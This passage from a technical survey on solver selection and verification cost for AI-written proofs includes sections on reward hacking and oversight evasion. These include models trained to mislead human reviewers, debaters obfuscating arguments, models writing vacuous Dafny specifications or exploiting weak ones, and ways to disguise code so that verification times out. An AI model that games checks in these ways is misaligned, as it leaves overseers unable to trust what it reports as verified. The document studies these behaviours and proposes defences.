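In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models propose a loop invariant for each of 866 C programs from SV-COMP. The verifier UAutomizer then checked, in two parallel queries, whether the invariant holds and whether the program's assertion holds if the invariant does. For example, one program asserts that x is not 700 at the end. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't help prove this. The invariant that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 is enough, because 700 is divisible by 7.

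For three of the strongest models, Wei and colleagues divided the failures into four kinds:

| Result | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer refuted the invariant | 78 | 56 | 110 |
| Invariant proved, but the assertion timed out | 96 | 139 | 160 |
| Only the invariant timed out | 245 | 230 | 209 |
| Both timed out | 110 | 121 | 145 |

Timeouts account for 82% to 90% of the failures. The counts don't match the paper's main results, in which UAutomizer verified 710 of GPT-5.2's invariants. They may come from runs with a different time limit, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

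Wei and colleagues also inspected 50 random timeouts by hand:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The invariant was identical to the assertion | 19 |
| The invariant was nearly identical to the assertion | 4 |
| The invariant was trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| The invariant was false | 7 |
| The invariant was true, but the program's assertion was false | 6 |
| The invariant was strong, but the proof still timed out | 5 |

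Only 13 of the 50 cases involved a false statement. In 23 cases, the model more or less restated the goal, which left the verifier with nearly the same proof. A tool could catch exact copies by comparing the text, but some restatements are harder to spot. In one program, the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, a rearrangement of the assertion y² − 2x + y = 0.

UAutomizer timed out on one of the trivial invariants the model proposed, c = y, although a short induction proves it. The loop starts with c and y at 0 and adds 1 to both in every iteration. It also adds y⁵ to x, and the program asserts an equation of degree six, so UAutomizer may have spent its time on arithmetic unrelated to the invariant. A predictor whose only input was the formula c = y would predict a quick proof.

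These timeouts aren't directly comparable with those in solver benchmarks. UAutomizer is a complete verifier, and its time limit for checking an invariant was only 1.2 times what it had needed for the original program. Some of the timeouts may therefore have come after only a few seconds. With GPT-5.2's invariants, Quokka solved 710 programs within 500 seconds and 761 within 1,200, but only 763 within 1,800.

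### A Dafny corpus without its drafts

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to write and verify 37 published algorithms, most of them about graphs. The finished files have about 74,500 lines, and Dafny verifies them all in about 20 minutes on six processor cores. The table shows some of them:

| Algorithm | Lines | Lemmas | Time (s) | Milliseconds per line |
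|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 274 | 7 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Schorr–Waite | 380 | 19 | 25.6 | 67 |
| Fleury | 1,422 | 52 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Borůvka | 3,008 | 82 | 19.8 | 7 |
| Lengauer–Tarjan | 3,812 | 126 | 122.1 | 32 |
| Biconnected components | 6,039 | 134 | 74.1 | 12 |
| Triconnectivity test | 9,731 | 370 | 226.4 | 23 |

Longer files tend to take longer, but the time per line varies by a factor of 25.

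These times cover only finished proofs, after the agent had dealt with the timeouts. An earlier version of the main Lengauer–Tarjan method had 36 timeouts and used about 2.1 billion of Z3's resource units. The agent then hid most definitions from the solver and supplied the facts it needed through separate lemmas. This reduced the number of obligations from 644 to 271 and resource use to 144 million units, about 7% of the earlier total. A predictor trained on the finished file would have no data on the earlier version.

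The work needed to verify code also depends on how Dafny groups assertions into queries. Checking the assertions separately reduced the work for one file, an algorithm for finding fully connected groups in a graph, from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. But with the same change, verification of the main method of Borůvka's algorithm ran out of memory until the agent hid some of the definitions. A predictor trained on separate assertions may therefore be wrong about grouped ones.

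The workflow also tested seven of the proofs that still failed after the agent had tried every technique for speeding them up, and all seven statements were false. In Quokka's sample, false statements were involved in only about a quarter of the timeouts. A likely reason is that the Dafny workflow had already repaired most of the statements that were true but slow to prove. The number of earlier repair attempts could therefore be a useful input for a predictor, though no formula includes it.

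Unfinished human work can contain false obligations too. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished file from the Atmosphere operating system. The model flagged five lemmas as needing corrected specifications, and human experts agreed. One lemma claimed that removing the first element of a non-empty sequence leaves no other element with the same value, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. Some of the difference between benchmarks and AI output may therefore come from comparing finished work with drafts, rather than human work with AI work.

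### Why a random split flatters a selector

Repeated drafts make the usual test of a selector misleading. Suppose a log contains n nearly identical versions of each obligation, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the log to training. The chance that a test formula has at least one near-copy in the training set is

1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹

This is 80% for two versions, 96% for three, and almost 100% for ten.

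In a hypothetical example, an agent writes ten drafts for each of 100 tasks. Solver A is faster on 50 tasks and solver B on the other 50, but nothing in the formulas helps predict which will be faster on a new task. A selector picks the solver that was faster on the most similar training formula. If the drafts are split randomly between training and test sets, the selector will be right almost every time, because it finds another draft of the same task. If all drafts of a task are kept in the same set, it will be right about half the time.

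Which formulas to keep together depends on how the team plans to use the selector:

| Keep on one side of the split | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| All drafts of one task | Performance on new functions in familiar projects |
| All tasks from one project | Performance on a new project |
| All formulas from one family or tool | Performance on a new source of formulas |
| All output from one language model | Performance after a switch to another model |
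| Everything after a certain date | Performance on future work, including new solver versions |

If a tool will use the first nine drafts to predict the tenth, near-copies of the test draft are legitimate training data, as long as the training set contains only drafts written before it.

Yang and colleagues made a similar check on the language models themselves. Atmosphere's code was not public before Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised its proofs. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks, compared with 81% overall, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its success. A team could test a selector the same way, on a project newer than the training data.

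Stricter splits also make results less precise. With the general agent, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.9 Verus runs per task on one project and 13.6 on another. A study of eight projects has roughly eight independent observations to support its conclusions about new projects, even if the eight projects produce thousands of formulas.

### Selectors on unfamiliar inputs

There are few measurements of how selectors perform on problems unlike their training data, and the results are mostly discouraging. As described earlier, MFH did much worse on unfamiliar SV-COMP tracks, and SMTgazer's schedules did worse than a fixed solver on sets of formulas absent from their training data.

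Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect problems when the test data differ from the training data. They note that most selectors assume both have the same distribution. They prove an upper bound on the expected error on new data for neural selectors that take a description of each solver, such as features of its code, as input. The bound grows with the chi-square distance between the training and test data, raised to the power 3/4, so doubling the distance multiplies this part of the bound by about 1.7. The researchers advise against large models when the shift is strong, because the network's weights amplify the error.

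In one common form, the chi-square distance is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all types of input, where p is a type's share of the inputs in use and q is its share of the training data. Suppose half of the inputs in use are failed drafts. The distance is 1.8 if failed drafts made up 10% of the training data, 24 if they made up 1%, and infinite if there were none. An upper bound doesn't determine the actual error, but these distances suggest even a modest number of failed drafts in the training set could help considerably.

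A selector that reads solver descriptions can also score a solver it has never run, which might be useful after an upgrade, but it may need much more training data. The bound includes a measure of how easily the model could fit random noise. Halving this measure takes about 16 times as many training examples when the distributions differ and four times as many when they match.

### Recognising shift and falling back

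As a precaution, a tool can check whether a new obligation resembles the training data by rescaling the features, measuring the distance to the nearest training formula, and flagging the obligation if that distance is unusually large. The check can only detect differences that the features capture. The small QF_BV files for which MachSMT selected solvers poorly would probably have passed it, and so could a formula deliberately made hard to solve while keeping its features ordinary.

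A tool can also compare its predictions with the results. If it predicts that 5% of obligations will time out, a batch of 200 should have about 10 timeouts, with a standard deviation of about 3. Twenty timeouts would be strong evidence that something had changed, if the obligations are independent. Drafts of the same proof tend to fail together, so using one obligation per task is safer.

When the predictions look unreliable, the tool can fall back on the single best solver, as MachSMT does after a poor result in cross-validation. If a project's obligations differ from the training benchmarks, the tool should compare the selector with the default solver on recent obligations from that project. It could run both the selector's choice and the default solver on a random 5% of obligations, and use the selector for the rest only while it has the better PAR-2 score. For Dafny and Verus, Z3 is a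 sensible default because developers have usually written their proofs to work with it. Trying another solver after a failure, as Where4 does, also limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

### Learning while the work arrives

An online selector updates its choices after every result, so it doesn't need to start with a benchmark. MedleySolver, a 2021 tool, does this for SMT solvers. It learns from the queries it has already processed and divides the time for each new one among several solvers.

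The main difficulty is that the selector only gets results for the solvers it runs. If it always runs Z3, it can't detect when cvc5 becomes the better choice. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A simple solution is to occasionally run a different solver, chosen at random.

Suppose a tool normally runs Z3 but uses cvc5 for a random 4% of obligations. After 10,000 obligations, it has 400 results for cvc5, and their average PAR-2 score is a fair estimate of what cvc5 would have scored on the whole batch. If the tool had used cvc5 only where Z3 failed, the average would make cvc5 look too weak. If cvc5's true timeout rate is 10%, 400 results estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Using only the last 1,000 obligations would let the tool react sooner to a change, but with just 40 cvc5 results,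 the standard error rises to 4.7 points.

When AI agents write the proofs, the selector also influences its own future data. If it picks a solver that times out on a valid proof, the agent may rewrite the proof, and the log will record the first draft as a failure. Occasionally rerunning a random sample of failed drafts with other solvers would reveal these mistakes.

A team can also retrain a selector on its own obligations, but running every solver on every formula is expensive. Some standard data sets for algorithm selection took more than 100 days of processor time to produce. Kuş, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Frugal Algorithm Selection*, tested three ways to reduce this cost:

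- **Uncertain cases first.** The tool runs solvers on the formulas for which the current model is least sure of the answer, instead of choosing formulas at random.
- **Timeout predictors.** A separate classifier for each solver predicts whether it will time out, and the selector ignores solvers that are expected to do so.
- **Rising time limits.** Training starts with a short limit, and the tool raises it when the selector stops improving on a validation set.

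Starting with a short time limit and raising it in steps saves time when a selector compares solvers in pairs, because each comparison only has to show which solver is faster. Suppose solver A takes 2 seconds and solver B would run for at least an hour. With a one-hour limit, the comparison takes 3,602 seconds. A 10-second limit cuts that to 12 seconds and still shows that A is faster.

Kuş and colleagues tried all eight combinations on six data sets. In most cases, they matched a selector trained on all the data with less than 60% of the labelling time. Using timeout predictors and rising limits together reduced the labelling time to as little as 10% on some data sets. The rising limits helped most. Choosing uncertain cases was no better than choosing at random, probably because it ignores how long each run takes.

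None of the six data sets involved SMT solvers, and the tests used ordinary cross-validation, so the savings under distribution shift are unknown. Data collected with short time limits can also show that A is faster than B but not whether B would finish after 20 seconds or never, and a scheduler needs that information.

### A direct test

VeruSAGE-Bench would be a good starting point for testing benchmark-trained selectors on AI-written proofs. Yang and colleagues have released the tasks and the records of the models' work. The four models in the table ran Verus about 30,000 times with the general agent. A researcher could try to reconstruct the drafts from these records, or rerun the agents and save every query.

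For each function, the test would compare obligations from the finished human proof, a finished AI proof and the failed AI drafts. The code and specification are the same in all three groups, so differences between projects wouldn't distort the comparison. Running a sample of 5,000 obligations through three solvers, with five reorderings of each formula and a 60-second limit per run, would take at most 1,250 hours of processor time. Repeating the runs with a newer version of one solver would measure the effect of an upgrade separately.

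The researcher would then train one selector on competition formulas, one on human-written Verus proofs and one on AI drafts, leaving out a different project each time for testing. The baselines would be Z3 alone and a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the formula. The researcher should compare PAR-2 scores, and also compare the predicted and actual processor time for each batch.

If a selector trained on human proofs beats Z3 on finished human proofs but not on finished AI proofs, the problem is probably the way models write proofs. If it does well on both but poorly on the drafts, the problem is more likely unfinished work in general. Human drafts would help confirm this, but developers rarely publish them. Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos had the same difficulty when testing ProofSaX, so they made failing proofs by deleting lines from finished ones. That would be an imperfect substitute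 here too, because real drafts can also contain false statements.

Replaying old queries can't show how an agent would have reacted to a different result, so the last stage should have agents work with each selector and count the cost of both the language model and processor time. With the general agent, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.2 minutes and $5.61 per task. Even if Verus had used 16 processors throughout, the processor time would have cost about 10 cents at 5 cents per processor-hour. In this setting, a selector would save far more money by preventing an unnecessary rewrite than by making the solver faster.

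## Code and proofs built to be expensive to verify

Someone who wants faulty code approved has a reason to make it slow to check if slow code sometimes gets approved anyway. Most slow proof obligations are probably accidental, such as a true invariant whose proof takes a long time. But verification can also become slower because training unintentionally rewards slowness, or because someone slows it deliberately.

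AI-written proofs are often unintentionally hard to verify. Researchers have also observed training that led models to produce work that is harder for people to check, and ordinary software and programs protected against analysis that were deliberately made hard to check. There seems to be no published case of a model learning to slow down an SMT solver because training rewarded it, or of an attacker using slow-to-check proof obligations to get faulty code past a deductive verifier. The arguments that these could happen are based on the evidence from human checking, ordinary software and protected programs.

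### When training makes outputs harder to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. Ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained than before, although correctness barely improved, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's programs had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. They were also less readable, which was a side effect because the reward depended only on the tests.

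Arguments can also become harder to check. In AI debate, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and another tries to find a false one, so a human judge only has to settle a narrow question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. They say this strategy emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

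A tired reviewer may approve code that is slow to check, whereas a solver times out without approving it. Training could still favour programs whose proof obligations are slow to check if it scores a timeout better than a refutation. Suppose a proved program earns 1, a timeout 0 and a refuted program −1. A faulty program then scores one point more if the solver times out before finding the counterexample. Giving timeouts and refutations the same score removes this incentive.

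The closest observed case is the specialised SAT solver described earlier, which was scored only on solving time and produced proofs that took a long time to check.

### Deliberately slow inputs

*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that searches for inputs that make a program slow. The tool changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the program execute the most instructions. It needs no information about what the program does.

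The tool found 250-byte files that took the decompression program bzip2 about 0.2 seconds to process, roughly 300 times as long as it took to process files from the first hour of the search. It also found 78 patterns, each ten characters or shorter, that took a text-matching library exponential time to match. It slowed one widely used sorting routine by only 26%. How much the tool can slow a program depends on the gap between the program's typical and worst-case runtimes, which is very large for SMT solvers.

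Some existing tools search for formulas that solvers take a long time to solve. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) mentions StringFuzz, which found two performance bugs in a solver for text strings, and BanditFuzz, which uses reinforcement learning to find performance problems. These tools are meant to help developers improve solvers. An attacker's task would be harder, because the slow formula would have to come from a program that looks like a reasonable solution.

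Software obfuscation is closer to that task. It rewrites a working program to make it harder to analyse, for example to protect a trade secret. Attackers can analyse such a program with symbolic execution. Banescu, Collberg and colleagues found that many existing obfuscation methods hardly resist this attack, and that the attack works easily on those that preserve the program's behaviour exactly. They then designed methods that change the behaviour in subtle but acceptable ways, which made the attack ineffective in practice. The more detailed the program's specification, the more of these changes it might rule out.

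How long it takes to analyse obfuscated code can be quite predictable. In *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner (2017) fitted regression models on a large set of C programs, many of them randomly generated. Their best model predicted attack time in seconds with over 90% accuracy for 80% of the programs. The most useful features described the solver's constraints, such as how many closely connected groups they form. These features were far more relevant than cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of how many paths a program has. Verification time might likewise be easier to predict from features of the proof obligations than from features of the source code.

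That accuracy applies to a fixed collection of programs. An author who can see the predictions could keep changing a program until its prediction is wrong.

### Gaming a cost predictor

If authors can query a predictor as often as they like, they can try many versions of a program and submit the one with the prediction they want, much as SlowFuzz keeps the slowest input.

Code that is predicted to verify quickly goes to the front of the queue. Suppose someone submits 500 obligations with a predicted runtime of one second each, and every one runs until it reaches a 60-second limit. Together they take over eight hours of processor time while other work waits. If the tool instead stops each run after two seconds and moves the obligation to the back of the queue, the delay is less than 17 minutes. However, this also delays obligations submitted in good faith whose runtimes were underestimated,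 and the tool may have to restart them.

Code that looks hopeless may escape a full check. This does little harm if the tool leaves the code unresolved and nobody uses it. But suppose a team approves some unresolved code after a brief review. Let r be the chance that the verifier refutes a faulty program and a the chance that the team approves it if it stays unresolved. If the verifier never proves faulty code correct, the program gets approved with probability

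(1 − r) · a

With r = 90% and a = 30%, this probability is 3%. If the author lowers r to 10% by disguising the program so that a filter usually stops the run early, the probability rises to 27%. With a = 0, it is zero whatever the author does. Never approving code because of a timeout or a prediction therefore removes this reason to make code slow or make it look hopeless to verify, although an attacker could still waste machine time.

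The drawback of this rule is that correct code with a slow proof stays blocked. In the Lean experiments by Milikic and colleagues, more than half of the candidate proofs that timed out after a minute were valid. Such code may pass with a longer run or a clearer proof, so a team should let authors resubmit it.

The same experiments give some evidence that training a model partly on a predictor's verdicts can make the predictor less reliable. As training went on, the predictor accepted a growing share of invalid proofs. The model may have learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, or its proofs may have become less like the predictor's training data.

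Random checks can expose disguised code. Suppose a tool ignores the predictions for a random 5% of obligations and runs them to the full limit. If an author disguises 100 obligations, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The tool must draw the sample after submission so that authors can't predict it. In the earlier example of 10,000 obligations, running the sample would take about an hour of processor time, compared with 19 hours for running everything.

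### Weak specifications that verify quickly

Rewarding code for being easy to verify creates the opposite problem. If someone deletes both `ensures` lines from `Max`, Dafny accepts the function almost immediately, whatever number it returns, because without a postcondition there is hardly anything left to prove.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written Dafny code has this problem. They reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, and generated ten programs per problem. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. The accepted programs had these postconditions:

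| Postcondition | Share of accepted programs |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| At least one, but none refers to a function or predicate from the specification | 3.4% |
| At least one refers to such a function or predicate | 1.9% |

For a program with no postcondition, Dafny still checks matters such as whether it terminates, but not whether it returns the right result. (Most of the programs were right anyway, and 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests.)

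The 1.9% figure slightly overstates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate predicate. Vempaty and colleagues say a plausible cause of the missing postconditions is that the example in the model's prompt had none. The example instead listed the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The study doesn't show that the model left out postconditions to make verification easier, and it didn't test a reward for fast verification.

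Rewarding a model for passing verification can teach it to write specifications that are trivially true. This happened in *Re:Form* (2025), which trained a model to write specifications for existing Dafny code and rewarded those that the verifier could prove. To prevent this, *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`, which any result satisfies, or `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Without this rule, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a useful one that fails verification.

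A model can also exploit weak specifications that it didn't write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs for given specifications, and its average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then inspected its programs for five of these tasks. In one, the specification only required the result to be non-negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

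Tan next took a larger set of 2,334 tasks and used a language model to remove those that were unfaithful, revealing or very easy, which left 1,149. In a new training run on the remaining tasks, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247. The new tasks were also harder, so the difference in reward doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications.

A reward for speed would strengthen this pressure. Suppose a verified program earns 1 point and loses 0.01 for each second of checking. With a full specification, a model has a 60% chance of success and checking takes 20 seconds on average, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With a nearly empty specification, it has a 99% chance and checking takes one second, so the expected score is 0.98. The nearly empty specification would score higher even without the time penalty, but the penalty increases its lead from 0.39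 to 0.58.

A training system can avoid this choice by fixing the specification in advance. Ma and colleagues count the obligations in the original task before the model starts, so adding an easy invariant such as `true` doesn't raise the score. One check compares the submitted specification with the original, and another looks for statements that make Dafny assume something without proof. Either check can reject a program that the verifier accepts. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, while a partial proof that passes both checks scores between 0 and 1. Someone still has to write a good specification first, as the tasks used by both Ma and Tan came with specifications already written.

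Checking that a postcondition exists and refers to the specification takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it isn't enough. In another system, Vempaty and colleagues enforced this rule for every component, but 11.5% of the system's 1,080 fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in translation or in the tests.

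A more direct check is to run the postcondition on outputs known to be wrong. If the task is to find the maximum of 5, 3 and 7, a postcondition that only requires a non-negative result would accept 0, which shows that it is too weak without calling a solver. The check can also reject a valid specification if the task has several correct answers and the test data list only one.

### Making the generator supply the proof

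Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, requires the producer of a program to send a proof with it. The recipient states the property to prove and checks the proof with a small program. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and an invalid proof fails the check, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer.

A proof is quick to check only if its format makes it so. A short Lean script can start a long search, as the proof with 526 cases did. A safer format spells out every step and limits the work per step. If each step takes at most a microsecond to check and the recipient accepts at most ten million steps, checking takes at most ten seconds, even for a proof designed to be slow.

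The limit on steps excludes correct programs whose shortest proofs exceed it, and the author may be unable to produce a proof in the required format at all. Z3, for instance, solved far fewer Dafny queries within a minute when it had to write proofs. An author can sometimes fix these problems by adding lemmas or restructuring the code, and a recipient can accept longer proofs for important programs, but some correct code will remain unapproved.

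Training affects whether a model learns to provide evidence. In prover-verifier games, developers train a model to give answers that a verifier can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward for declaring code correct without a certificate, whether or not the claim is true. With such a reward, the checker must establish whether the code is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues place this burden on the prover in debates where no formal proof is available. The prover splits its answer into claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to identify a probability that is too high or too low. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins, so an argument too complicated for anyone to check no longer helps the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount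 of computation.

This protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an answer is right only if 100 independent claims are all true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%, the chance that all are true is 37%. The prover loses if every efficient argument for a true answer is fragile, meaning that its conclusion changes a lot when the probabilities shift slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't distinguish correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones.

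### Caps, restricted programs and fees

A cap on resources limits the damage from any one submission, but it has to cover every stage of checking. After attacks in 2011 slowed PHP and other languages by causing many hash table collisions, PHP added an optional limit on collisions. Petsios and colleagues note that similar attacks appeared in 2015 through PHP's code for reading JSON data. A verifier that caps only solver time could likewise run out of memory while parsing a program or building its formulas. The cap also has to apply to each author's total, or an attacker could split one large submission into thousands of small ones.

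A cap on verification time blocks correct programs with long proofs as well as attacks. One compromise is to reserve part of the machine time for longer runs and divide it equally among authors. Correct code that is hard to verify then has a chance of approval, and no author can use up the others' shares.

Another approach is to accept only programs written in a form that is quick to check. Linux does this for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the kernel. Before one runs, the kernel's verifier simulates its possible paths and tracks what each variable could contain. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is safe. It also rejects any program that would require it to process more than a million instructions, so no submission can make it run indefinitely. Like Z3's `rlimit`, this limit doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

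Each independent yes/no branch can double the number of paths. A program with 20 such branches in a row has 1,048,576 paths, which would exceed the limit even at one instruction per path. The verifier avoids much of this work by abandoning a path when it reaches a situation already shown to be safe. It still rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. Until 2019, it rejected every program with a loop, even one that obviously ended after ten rounds. Linux developers later allowed loops if the verifier can establish that they end.

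These restrictions work partly because the kernel mainly has to check that a program ends and accesses memory safely. A deductive verifier often has to prove that a program returns the right result, which may need quantifiers or complicated invariants. A team could still require a restricted style for most code, for example by banning non-linear arithmetic, and use slower methods for the exceptions.

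Finally, the checker's operator can charge authors for the processor time their submissions use. At 5 cents per processor-hour, 1,000 submissions that each run for ten minutes would cost the author about $8. That wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would pay for the machines. An honest author would pay only 50 cents for even a ten-hour proof. If machines are scarce, the price would have to rise with demand, and authors with little money would find it harder to submit code that is correct but difficult to verify. Refunding the fee when a proof succeeds would help them.

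For a model in training, the fee would be a deduction from its reward, and the size of the deduction matters more. Suppose the specification is fixed, success earns 1 point, and each second of checking again deducts 0.01. A correct program that takes 200 seconds to check and succeeds 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the model would learn to avoid such programs. Capping the total deduction at 0.2 raises the expected score to 0.7. The model still has an incentive to produce a proof that is quicker to check, but giving up on a hard problem no longer scores better than solving it.
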